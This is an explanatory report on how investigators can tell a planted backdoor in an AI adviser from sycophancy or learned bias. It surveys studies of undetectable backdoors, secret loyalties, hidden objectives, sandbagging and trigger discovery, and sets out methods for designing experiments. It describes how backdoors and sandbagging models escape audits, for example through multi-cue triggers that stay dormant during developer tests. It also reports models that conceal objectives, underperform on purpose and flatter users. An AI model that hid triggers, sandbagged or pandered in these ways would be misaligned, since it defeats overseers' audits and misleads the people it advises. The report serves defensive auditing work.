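### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The identical-behaviour argument holds even for investigators with unlimited time. An attacker can also exploit real investigators' limited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

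In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a signature checker that runs alongside the normal network. To get a loan approved, the company computes a signature for the application and writes it into details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount. When the checker finds a valid signature, it overrides the model's decision.

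This works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), provided that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. But the backdoor is hidden only from people who test the model from outside. Somebody with the weights might notice the checker, even though they couldn't forge a signature to set off the backdoor.

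For a much narrower group of networks, the weights don't help either. In a random-feature network, the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. An attacker who controls the random numbers can hide a key in them. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with the weights and the training data. This backdoor is easier to copy, because the attacker adds the same key to every input and a single triggered input can reveal it.

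Unlike training a random-feature network, training a language model adjusts all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. The signature method works on more kinds of networks, but someone has to build the checker into the network, which is harder than adding poisoned text to the training data.

Poisoned text probably can't do the same. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples, which mark the inputs that get the planted response. Because training has to learn the rule from those examples, an investigator with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way.

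Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one number in the list, the models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a simulated investigator reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, the models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new lists, and neither did the investigator.

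This result concerns reconstructing a trigger from examples, so it doesn't help anyone who has none. The ministry has one suspicious case. If the trigger were a random reference number, it would be easy to learn from a few hundred labelled prompts but very hard to guess without them.

These theorems don't cover the ministry's suspected trigger, because undetectable backdoors need triggers that almost never occur in ordinary inputs, and R's name appears in every briefing about R. An attacker who used a signature as the trigger would have to get coded text into the ministry's prompts, perhaps through a retrieved document. If the logs contained that text, replaying it would reproduce the skewed advice, and changing almost any character that the signature covered should remove the skew. Ordinary bias would rarely disappear after such a small change.

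### Why auditors ask for more access

Relying on outputs also raises practical objections, most of which don't involve cryptography. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, such as the model and a filter that screens its answers. As with a failed trigger search, a finite number of clean answers can't rule out failures.

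Access to a model's weights allows kinds of tests that outputs alone do not. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. With only the outputs, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

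The ministry could use this test to check whether the model registers an analyst's hawkish or dovish views, but only a negative result would be informative, because a model may well register those views without using them in its advice.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, partly because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. It accepts that some audits need more, so the two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Testing how the system behaves in practice is important for the ministry because the weights are only part of the system. For example, nobody could have found the altered system prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies by inspecting Grok's weights.

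### Looking for a loyalty from outside

Lamerton and Roger measured how far black-box auditing gets when a planted loyalty is certainly there. They audited their three models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, with five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties;
- writing the first words of its answer, so that it continues from a partial confession;
- doing the same in a section marked as private reasoning;
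- removing the chat format and letting the model complete a sentence about its loyalty;
- sending an opening message, then letting the model write both sides of the conversation.

The researchers ran each technique's ten prompts three times, for a total of 150 attempts per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. An attempt counted as a success only if the model revealed the loyalty it actually had. Vague confessions to hidden objectives did not count, because models under this kind of pressure often invent them.

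| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Best result for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition as well | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the condition | 5% | 3% | 6% | 17% |
| Both the beneficiary and the condition | 5% | 13% | 17% | 33% |

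Knowing the politician's name helped, but knowing when the loyalty would activate did not help at all. The untrained versions of the models scored 0% at every level, so successes, though rare, were evidence of a trained loyalty.

The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Its scores barely separated trained from untrained models until it was given both the politician and the condition. Even then, the trained models showed the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of conversations, and the smallest untrained model still looked more loyal than its trained version.

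To check that the loyalty was to one particular politician, Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on the middle-sized model with four other politicians' names swapped in, the same kind of change as the ministry's replacement of R with S. The detection rate was 18% for the real beneficiary and between 4% and 8% for the others. With 50 attempts per name, the difference between 18% and 8% could be luck, but all four substitutes scored lower, and a similar test with Petri pointed the same way on three of its four scores.

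An auditor could in principle test every combination of beneficiary and condition. With 20 possible beneficiaries and 50 possible conditions, this would take 20,000 conversations if the auditor ran 20 per combination, as the researchers did.

The ministry is better placed than most of these auditors. It has a suspicious transcript, and because the advice favours somebody, it may already suspect who benefits. It also has the prompt that produced the advice, which may well contain the trigger. In tests, the planted behaviour appeared in most conversations that met its condition, far more often than the fixed techniques exposed it. The low detection rates therefore apply mainly to audits that start without an incident.

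The guess can be wrong, though. Standing down on the frontier helps R, but it may also help a neighbour that sells to both sides or a party that wants the ministry's government to look weak. Investigators who consider only R would treat every result as evidence for or against R, so it would be sensible to list the other parties that gain before running more tests.

### Screening the training data

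Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. For three versions of the middle-sized model, they mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary ones. They then took a random sample of 100 conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each was as training data, from 1 to 5. They didn't tell it about the politician or the loyalty.

| Share of data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
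|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Even one correctly flagged conversation could start an investigation. The fixed techniques did much worse on the same models, succeeding in at most 1 of 30 attempts when the auditor knew the politician's identity. Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring data and examining models' internals are probably both necessary alongside black-box tests, although they did not try any internal methods.

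This success may not carry over to a real case. In each sample, the screen gave its top rating to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of them. At that rate, screening 10 million documents would produce around 200,000 false alarms. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If 250 were hidden among 10 million, a random sample of 100 would have a 1 in 400 chance of including at least one of them.

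Any reader would find the poisoned conversations concerning, because they also encouraged violence and sabotage. But an article that dwells on the cost of fighting R would look like ordinary journalism. The ministry would do better to collect everything in the data about R and S, compare the two sets and check where any unusual batch came from.

### An audit with and without the data

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much different kinds of access help auditors. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in AI training would reward, and to conceal this. The model had learned about the graders from invented documents describing 52 quirks, much like the false beliefs in the *Diff Mining* test. Four teams who knew none of this then had about three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

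| Team's access | Result | Researcher-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| Weights and training data | Succeeded | 31 |
| Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 10 |
| Prompts and answers only | Failed | More than 70, without finding it |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up only 1 in 10,000 of the texts they received. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active when the model read a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, and one of those features led the team to the documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning could also have found them.

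The team without sparse autoencoders also had the weights but never used them. Its members got hints by writing the start of the model's private reasoning for it, and searched the data for odd-looking names and phrases. This suggests the training data mattered more than the weights, so the ministry should probably ask its supplier for the data first.

The team that had only prompts and answers noticed many odd behaviours but identified fewer than 15% of those related to the hidden objective. It could not rule out that someone had directly trained the model to produce each odd behaviour. The training data would have ruled out many of these explanations, because it contained no examples of some of the behaviours. The ministry has the same difficulty telling whether someone trained its model to stand down against R or the habit came from something else.

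This team failed even though the model's outputs could have given it the answer. The model would describe all 52 quirks if someone asked it about the invented Oxford study that supposedly discovered them, but the team never thought to ask.

The game had only four teams, which differed in size and background. It also favoured anyone with the data, because the documents explicitly described what the graders liked. But if the ministry's model learned its caution from thousands of slightly gloomy articles about R, no single document would reveal the cause.

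### An audit with the weights that still failed

Auditors with access to the weights still failed to classify most of the models correctly in a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two other organisations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to find those two. In the first round it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

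After the first round, the auditors suspected all three honest models and judged one of the sandbaggers to be the only model fit for use. That sandbagger imitated a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked natural. Two of the honest models had harmless quirks the first team had added as decoys, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors may have overstated their confidence because the rules rewarded it, but their classifications were still wrong.

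The third honest model is a practical example of identical behaviour. It was a copy of the small model the auditors used as their trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing so that it seemed larger. The auditors expected a model of that apparent size to do better, so its ordinary failures looked deliberate, and they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules stopped them from trying to identify the original model, which would have exposed the padding. The ministry could reduce this kind of error by not telling the people who judge each answer which model wrote it.

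The most useful technique was to train each model on a single correct answer and see how much its score rose. One of the sandbaggers improved so sharply that the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to try this on the other, but later analysis showed that it would have gained 35 percentage points on the task where it was underperforming. Some honest models improved too, one by 10 points. The method also requires tasks with known correct answers, and there is no known correct answer to whether to stand down at a frontier.

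### Evidence from inside the model

The auditors in the sandbagging game also used probes, simple classifiers that test a model's activations for one property. They trained these by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how its activations differed. One sandbagger scored high on the probes across many tasks, more consistently than any other model. The auditors had judged that model fit for use and did not trust the probe evidence enough to rely on it.

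The auditors had reasons to doubt the probes. The decoy double negatives set off the probes in two models, one of them honest. The probe on the other sandbagger's final layer did not work, and the auditors rightly ignored it after checking it. Another honest model looked suspicious only because they had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. A probe for deception may also be the wrong tool for the ministry, because a model can learn to be cautious about R without representing its advice as dishonest.

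Internal evidence is also easy to over-interpret. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless backdoor in which three Latin words make a model continue English text in French. It uses sparse autoencoders to find features active when the trigger is present, some of which separate triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly. It then tests whether the features cause the switch to French by turning them off in triggered prompts and up in clean ones.

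Many of the best detectors had little effect on the language. The features that did affect it were mostly in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to. In one set of tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off selected features there cut the rate of French answers by up to 79 percentage points. Turning up a feature made up to 95% of clean prompts continue in French. A similar backdoor for German was just as easy to detect but much harder to control, with at most 7% of clean prompts switching in a comparable test.

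The ministry should therefore expect to find features that respond to R, since any model that can discuss R will probably have them. It would learn more by switching off a candidate feature and checking whether the gap between R and S closes. Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger in advance. An auditor who doesn't know it needs a way to find candidates, such as training a clean model to imitate the suspect model and looking for prompts on which the two still differ.

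Even a feature that controls the gap might not identify its cause. Antoun and colleagues build on earlier work on the same models, which found that the trigger takes over the machinery the model already uses for French instead of creating a separate mechanism. A planted caution about R might likewise reuse what the model had learned about R from ordinary writing. Sabotage and dataset bias could then look much alike inside the model, as they do in its outputs.

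## Does the skew follow the user's views or a hidden condition?

Sycophancy should be easier to distinguish from sabotage and dataset bias than those two are from each other, because it depends on what the user appears to think, and the ministry can change that. If the analyst had already told the model that a war over the frontier would be pointless, the model may simply have agreed.

### How to measure sycophancy

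The usual method is to ask the same question with the user stating one view, the opposite view or no view. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions, then asked again after adding a line such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The feedback became more positive when the user said they liked the text and more negative when they said they disliked it. In a separate test on factual questions, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

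*SWAY* (2026) defines a model as sycophantic if it would have answered differently had the user taken the other side. One agreeable answer isn't enough to show sycophancy, since the user may have been right.

Models also change their answers when the user has said nothing new. If the ministry's model recommends standing down in 20% of runs, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). An analyst who asked once before giving an opinion and once afterwards could easily mistake such a change for sycophancy.

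Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, correct for this by running each conversation in two versions. In both, the model has already answered and then has to answer again. In one version the user disagrees first, while in the other that line is missing and everything else is identical. The measure is:

effect = share of answers that change with the user's line − share that change without it

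If 55% of answers change with the line and 15% change without it, the effect is 40 percentage points. Huang and Zhang tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly on short stories about whether the narrator had done something wrong. Four of the models show how much the result depends on what the user says:

| Model | Effect when the user states the opposite view | Effect when the user mildly questions the answer |
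|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 points | 4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |

The models' rankings on the two kinds of remark were almost unrelated. The ministry therefore has to test the kind that appears in its log, because a model that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may still be swayed by "I think we should pull back".

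Sycophancy was also much stronger when a model was undecided. The effect of a stated opinion was about 40 points larger on stories where at least 4 of a model's 21 initial answers had gone the other way than on stories where all 21 agreed. A model that stands down in 20% to 30% of runs would count as undecided by this measure, so a large sycophantic effect would not be surprising in the ministry's case.

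The wording of the neutral question also matters. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions. Telling the model "I've settled on" an option raised agreement in 105 of them, and by 24 points on average. Turning the neutral question into a statement ending in "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average. With GPT-5.6 Luna, "I've settled on" raised agreement by 48 points and "right?" lowered it by 28. Agreement on the neutral question itself ranged from 31% to 71%, depending on its wording. Comparing a dovish remark directly with a nearly identical hawkish one is therefore safer than comparing each with a neutral question.

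Some tests use a stricter rule that works better for clear-cut cases than for small skews. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) keeps a question only if three neutral phrasings all get the same answer in at least four of five samples each. It then calls the model sycophantic if at least four of five answers match the user's opposing view. A model that stood down in 20% of neutral runs and 60% of runs with a dovish user would meet both requirements only about 14% of the time, despite the 40-point shift.

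### The GPT-4o rollback

A model's sycophancy can change within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April it was clear that the model was too eager to please. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

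So in less than a week, users could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with a corrected system prompt, and then the old one again. If the ministry received the suspect advice on that Saturday, replaying its prompts on Wednesday's service would probably have understated how much the model had been following the user's views.

This happened without anyone sabotaging the model. One of the changes rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI thinks this favoured agreeable answers. Sharma and colleagues had already found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answers people preferred. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI also found that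 memory sometimes made the problem worse, so the ministry should compare the analyst's account with one that has no saved memories.

### Crossing the user's view with the suspected condition

To separate sycophancy from a response to the suspected condition, the presence of R, the ministry can test every combination of user view and rival. It writes a dovish remark, such as "I don't think we can afford to fight here", and a hawkish one, such as "I don't think we can afford to back down here". It then adds each remark to the R and S versions of the logged prompt, which gives four groups of runs.

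Let DR be the stand-down rate for a dovish user when the rival is R, HS the rate for a hawkish user when the rival is S, and so on. The two main effects are averages:

effect of the user's view = [(DR − HR) + (DS − HS)] / 2

effect of the condition = [(DR − DS) + (HR − HS)] / 2

The interaction measures whether R makes more difference with one kind of user than with the other:

interaction = (DR − DS) − (HR − HS)

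Four possible results, with rates in per cent and effects in points, look like this:

| Result | DR | DS | HR | HS | Effect of view | Effect of condition | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sycophancy | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple backdoor | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Two causes that add up | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Skew only when both are present | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

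The first result would show that the advice follows the user's views and that R's name makes no difference in this scenario. It wouldn't prove that the sycophancy was unintended, because developers can deliberately train a model to please. Marks and colleagues, for example, gave a model the hidden objective of pleasing automated graders.

The second result would rule out the model's agreement with these remarks as the cause of the gap, but ordinary caution about R would produce the same four numbers as a backdoor.

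The last two rows have identical main effects and differ only in their interaction. In the third row, ordinary sycophancy and ordinary caution about R could each add 20 points. In the fourth, a dovish user and R make a difference only in combination.

With 100 runs per group, the interaction in the fourth row would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, so a result of 40 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Detecting an interaction of 10 points would take about 540 runs per group, the same number as the comparison with a reference model.

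### When the skew needs both

The fourth result could come from a backdoor triggered by the kind of user. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger planted worked somewhat like this, since it depended on the user's existing views as well as on the politician. An attacker might well prefer such a trigger because a dovish official is less likely to question advice to stand down. Also, a tester who expresses no opinion would never see the skew.

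But sycophancy that is stronger on one topic could produce the same numbers. If the model is less certain what to do about R than about S, a dovish remark may sway its advice more when the rival is R.

An interaction can also appear when no part of the model links R to dovish users, because two small pushes can add up to change the answer. Suppose the log-odds of standing down start at −2, and R's name and a dovish remark each add 1.2, where log-odds means ln(p / (1 − p)) and p is the chance of standing down. Either one alone leaves the log-odds at −0.8, and both together raise them to 0.4. At temperature 0 the model gives the more likely answer, so it always stands down when R's name and the dovish remark are both present and never does otherwise.

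If the ministry sampled the same model at temperature 1, the four rates would be about 60%, 31%, 31% and 12%. The interaction would be about 10 percentage points but zero in log-odds. The ministry should therefore use sampled answers and calculate the interaction both ways. In the fourth row of the table, the interaction is 1.8 in log-odds, so two independent pushes can't explain it.

Runs in which the user states no view can help separate the remaining explanations. If the model is more sycophantic about R, a hawkish remark should also shift its advice, perhaps giving 60% for dovish users, 40% with no stated view and 20% for hawkish users. If the trigger requires a dovish user, the rate with no stated view should stay near 20%.

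However, ordinary sycophancy can also look one-sided. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models survey questions and changed only how the person asking described themselves. With no description, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when they claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

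This may be partly because there was less room to move left. The models also seem to have made assumptions about who was asking. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time even when the prompt didn't describe the person. Similarly, a model that sees a defence ministry's briefing may assume that its reader is hawkish. A dovish remark would then change its advice much more than a hawkish one, which is the pattern the ministry would expect from a backdoor triggered by dovish users.

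### Triggers keyed to the user's identity

A backdoor can also depend on who the user is, regardless of their opinions. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with speech models that behaved differently when they heard one person's natural voice. Two of the models replaced the speech with a planted phrase in 90% and 97% of new recordings of that person, and in at most 1.7% of recordings in the main test on other speakers.

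On the first of those models, the attack's average success rate fell to between 50% and 68% for four other targets, and some similar voices set off the behaviour by mistake. Further training on clean recordings removed the backdoor from one model but was less reliable on another.

The main difficulty for an investigator is that a transcript doesn't record the voice. If the ministry's adviser accepts speech directly and the trigger is the minister's voice, typing in the same words would never set it off. The ministry would need the original recording, and it could ask several other people to read the same words aloud.

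The sabotage could also be in a separate speech-recognition model that transcribes the user's words for the adviser. Krčo and colleagues also trained such a model to add or remove a "not" when the target spoke. This worked in 35% of suitable recordings, but the training made the model's ordinary transcripts less accurate. If the model turned the minister's "we should not withdraw" into "we should withdraw", an adviser that had not been tampered with might then agree. The four-way experiment on the typed text would correctly indicate that the adviser was only being sycophantic, but finding the sabotage would require comparing the transcript with the recording.

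In text, the identifying detail could be a login name, a saved profile or a claimed job. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, tested a redistribution backdoor for federal staff.

### Changing the beneficiary or the user's role

If the skew appears only when the user is dovish and the rival is R, the ministry can keep the dovish remark and replace R with T and U, the other comparable rivals from its replays. In Lamerton and Roger's similar test, auditors detected the loyalty more often with the real beneficiary's name than with any substitute.

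Scenarios in which R gains if the ministry fights would also help. Suppose R asks for troops against a common enemy. A model loyal to R would recommend sending them, while a model that is generally cautious or agrees with a dovish user would recommend staying out. A model with a crude backdoor that makes it recommend standing down whenever R appears would also recommend staying out, so that advice wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

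The other control keeps the remark and changes the user's claimed role, for example from a junior analyst to a deputy minister, an army chief or a peace negotiator. The ministry should also run each role without the remark, because a role can suggest an opinion.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 American policy questions. They gave each model a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, both or neither, and scored its answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right). All 13 models moved towards the position they associated with the group, even when the user expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5's answers differed by 15.8 points between right-leaning and left-leaning descriptions, but moved slightly against stated opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's answers differed by 4.6 points between descriptions and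 10.3 between opinions.

A change that follows the user's role is therefore not good evidence of a backdoor by itself. How role and opinion combine may be more revealing. In all 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested, the two together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. If a deputy minister's title and a dovish remark each did nothing alone but added 40 points together, the ministry's model would behave quite differently from those 13. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the 13 models were answering questions about American politics.

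The ministry also has to keep the documents in the prompt the same. Kumar and Chopra (2026) found in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models. A user who claimed to be an expert usually had less influence. In three open models, removing an internal signal associated with sources cut agreement with sources by 65 to 80 points, while removing the signal associated with users affected that agreement much less. A model can therefore resist its user and still follow a dovish memo in its retrieved documents.

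The possible results, with the dovish remark held fixed, support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The rate rises for R but not for S, T or U | A cause specific to R | A backdoor, learned caution about R, or stronger sycophancy about R |
| The rate rises for R, T and U | Sycophancy or general caution, with S as an exception | A backdoor with a broader trigger |
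| The advice favours R even when that means fighting | A lean towards R itself | Whether anyone planted it |
| The rate rises equally for every role | A cause that doesn't depend on these roles | A trigger based on the dovish view, or on an identity the ministry didn't test |
| The rate follows the views that each role suggests | Ordinary sycophancy towards the user's apparent identity | A trigger that uses the same apparent views |
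| The rate rises for one role but not for similar ones | A condition tied to that role | A false trigger |

Testing every combination of three stances, four states and five roles would take 32,400 runs, with 540 for each of the 60 groups. If the ministry used only the dovish remark and compared R with S for each role, it would need 5,400 runs. It would then have to confirm any surprising result on new scenarios.

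## Do triggers made of meaning and context defeat replay?

Apart from random sampling, a model's answer depends only on its weights, its settings and its complete input. If the ministry restores all three exactly, a replay will reproduce the skewed advice at its original rate, whatever the trigger is. But if the trigger is made of meaning or context, the log may omit the part of the input that activates it, and editing the input one piece at a time may not reveal which part that is.

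### What a trigger can respond to

| The trigger responds to | Example in the ministry's case | What the investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| A topic or entity | The rival is R, under any name or description | Comparable rivals and unrelated topics |
| A combination of cues | The rival is R and the briefing mentions ceasefire talks | Tests of the cues together and apart |
| A date or news event | R has held its election | The date and the news articles the model received |
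| Earlier turns of the conversation | The model used a certain word two answers ago | The whole transcript, including the model's own answers |
| The model's own reading of the situation | The model judges that its advice could decide the crisis in R's favour | Many varied situations in which R stands to gain |

The most serious gaps in a log are missing dates and earlier turns. A replay run next month will have next month's date unless somebody resets it. Krčo and colleagues cite work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, so the final message alone would not contain all of it. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports that some backdoors carry hidden state from one session to the next, so an investigator with only the last session would be missing part of the trigger.

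The trigger can also be in the model's own writing, and *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) studies such an attack. Suppose the ministry's model uses a certain word in 10% of its first answers, and that this word raises its later stand-down rate from 20% to 60%. If the investigators resend only the analyst's messages and let the model write new answers, the rate will be 24% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%), which is easy to mistake for no effect. If they restore the original transcript with the word in it, the rate will be 60%.

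### Why single changes mislead

Suppose the log is complete and the logged prompt contains two suspicious cues, R's name and a mention of ceasefire talks. The model stands down in 60% of runs when the backdoor is active and in 20% otherwise. At least four rules fit the log:

| Rule | Neither cue | R only | Talks only | Both, as logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R alone suffices | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
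| The talks alone suffice | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Either one suffices | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only both together work | 20% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

If either cue alone triggers the backdoor, deleting just R or just the talks from the logged prompt leaves the rate at 60%, so investigators who test only single deletions would wrongly conclude that neither cue matters. If the backdoor needs both cues, adding just one to a clean prompt leaves the rate at 20%, so investigators who test only single additions would reach the same wrong conclusion.

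Testing all four combinations of the two cues distinguishes the rules. In the last two rows, each cue has an average effect of 20 points, but the interaction is −40 points when either cue alone triggers the backdoor and +40 points when the backdoor requires both.

The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted follows the rule in the last row. It needed both the right politician and a user with the relevant extreme views, and with the politician alone it appeared in only 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations. Banerjee and Aarne explain that an attacker might want such a rule because the backdoor will stay dormant during a developer's internal tests if one of the cues is unlikely to appear in them, such as the name of a particular customer.

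### Testing several cues together

A factorial design tests every combination of the suspected cues. With k cues, each either present or absent, there are 2^k combinations. For two or three cues, the investigators can cover them all by deleting each cue from the logged prompt and adding each one to a clean prompt. With more cues, single changes reach only a small part of the table:

| Cues | Combinations that single changes reach | All combinations | Runs, at 20 per combination | Average effect of each cue if the skew needs all of them |
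|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 80 | 20 points |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 320 | 5 points |
| 6 | 14 | 64 | 1,280 | 1.25 points |
| 10 | 22 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 0.08 points |

Twenty runs per combination are enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 20% with 80% power, but detecting a 10-point difference would take 290 runs per combination.

If a backdoor needs any two of four cues, changing one cue at a time can fail to identify any of them. Deleting one cue from a logged prompt that contains all four leaves three, so the skew remains. Adding one cue to a clean prompt gives only one, so the skew never appears.

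Analysts usually summarise a factorial experiment by averaging each cue's effect over all the combinations. As the last column of the table shows, this nearly hides a skew that needs all six of six cues, because the skew appears in only one of the 64 combinations. The ministry should also look at the individual combinations and retest any that stand out, since about three of the 64 would do so by chance.

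Investigators can use fewer runs if they start by deleting one cue at a time from the logged prompt. If the skew needs every cue, each deletion will drop the rate to 20%. If no single deletion lowers the rate, they can delete cues in pairs. Six cues make 15 pairs, so this would take 300 runs and reveal any two cues that can substitute for each other.

Fractional designs also reduce the testing needed, by using only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. With four cues, the ministry could test only the eight combinations that contain none, two or all four of them. If R and the talks together cause the skew, the rate will be 60% in two of the eight, the one with just those cues and the one with all four.

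This smaller design can't show whether the skew needs all four cues or only three, or which three, because in each case only the combination with all four will show the skew. Testing the full set with each cue removed in turn would settle this, and would bring the total to 12 combinations instead of 16. For ten cues, a standard design with 32 combinations can separate each cue's own effect from the effects of pairs, but it would be poor at finding a skew that needs many cues at once.

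### When an edit changes the right advice

These designs assume that investigators can add or remove a cue cleanly. That is easy when the cue is a reference number but harder when it is a meaning, because a paraphrase may leave the trigger in place. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained a Qwen model on harmful medical advice that always came with the same formatting instruction. With that instruction, 21.8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The rate was 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings of the instruction, and less than 0.2% without it.

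Both rewordings kept the formatting tags that the original instruction mentioned, so the model may have been responding partly to those tags. Either way, an investigator who reworded the instruction and still saw the bad behaviour could wrongly conclude that the instruction played no part in it.

Removing a semantic cue means changing what the ministry's prompt says, which may also change what a good adviser would recommend. Standing down makes more sense during ceasefire talks than without them. If the suspect model recommends standing down 60% of the time when the prompt mentions talks and 20% when it doesn't, part of that difference may be sound judgement.

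A reference model can help estimate how much of the suspect model's 40-point drop the talks explain. If the reference model, which is presumed clean, drops from a rate of 35% to 20% after the same edit, the talks account for about 15 points and the other 25 remain unexplained. The ministry has to run every edit on both models.

### Working backwards from the advice

A factorial design also needs a list of candidate cues. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to derive one from the model's internal activity. They assumed an auditor knows what the model does wrong but not when it does it. Their main method searches for an adjustment to the internal activity that makes the model give the planted reply to ordinary prompts. A sparse autoencoder then translates the adjustment into readable features, which should describe the trigger. A quicker method skips the search and calculates which features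 would most increase the probability of the reply.

Both methods worked on simple backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One version of the model gave a fixed reply whenever a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The main method ranked features for both topics among its top three. The quicker method first found only snow. It found fruit once the researchers gave it prompts already about snow, because one of the two required cues was then in place.

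Qin then took a blind test on a model that Hua had trained. Qin knew only the model's reply, which told users not to rely on pseudoscience. The main method returned a list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, and irrelevant ones such as medical conditions and email. Qin tested sets of prompts that combined these features in different ways and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

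The reply was a strong hint about the trigger in that case. The researchers acknowledge that all their planted replies related to the triggers, but they recovered a simpler fruit model's trigger from the words "I won't answer" alone.

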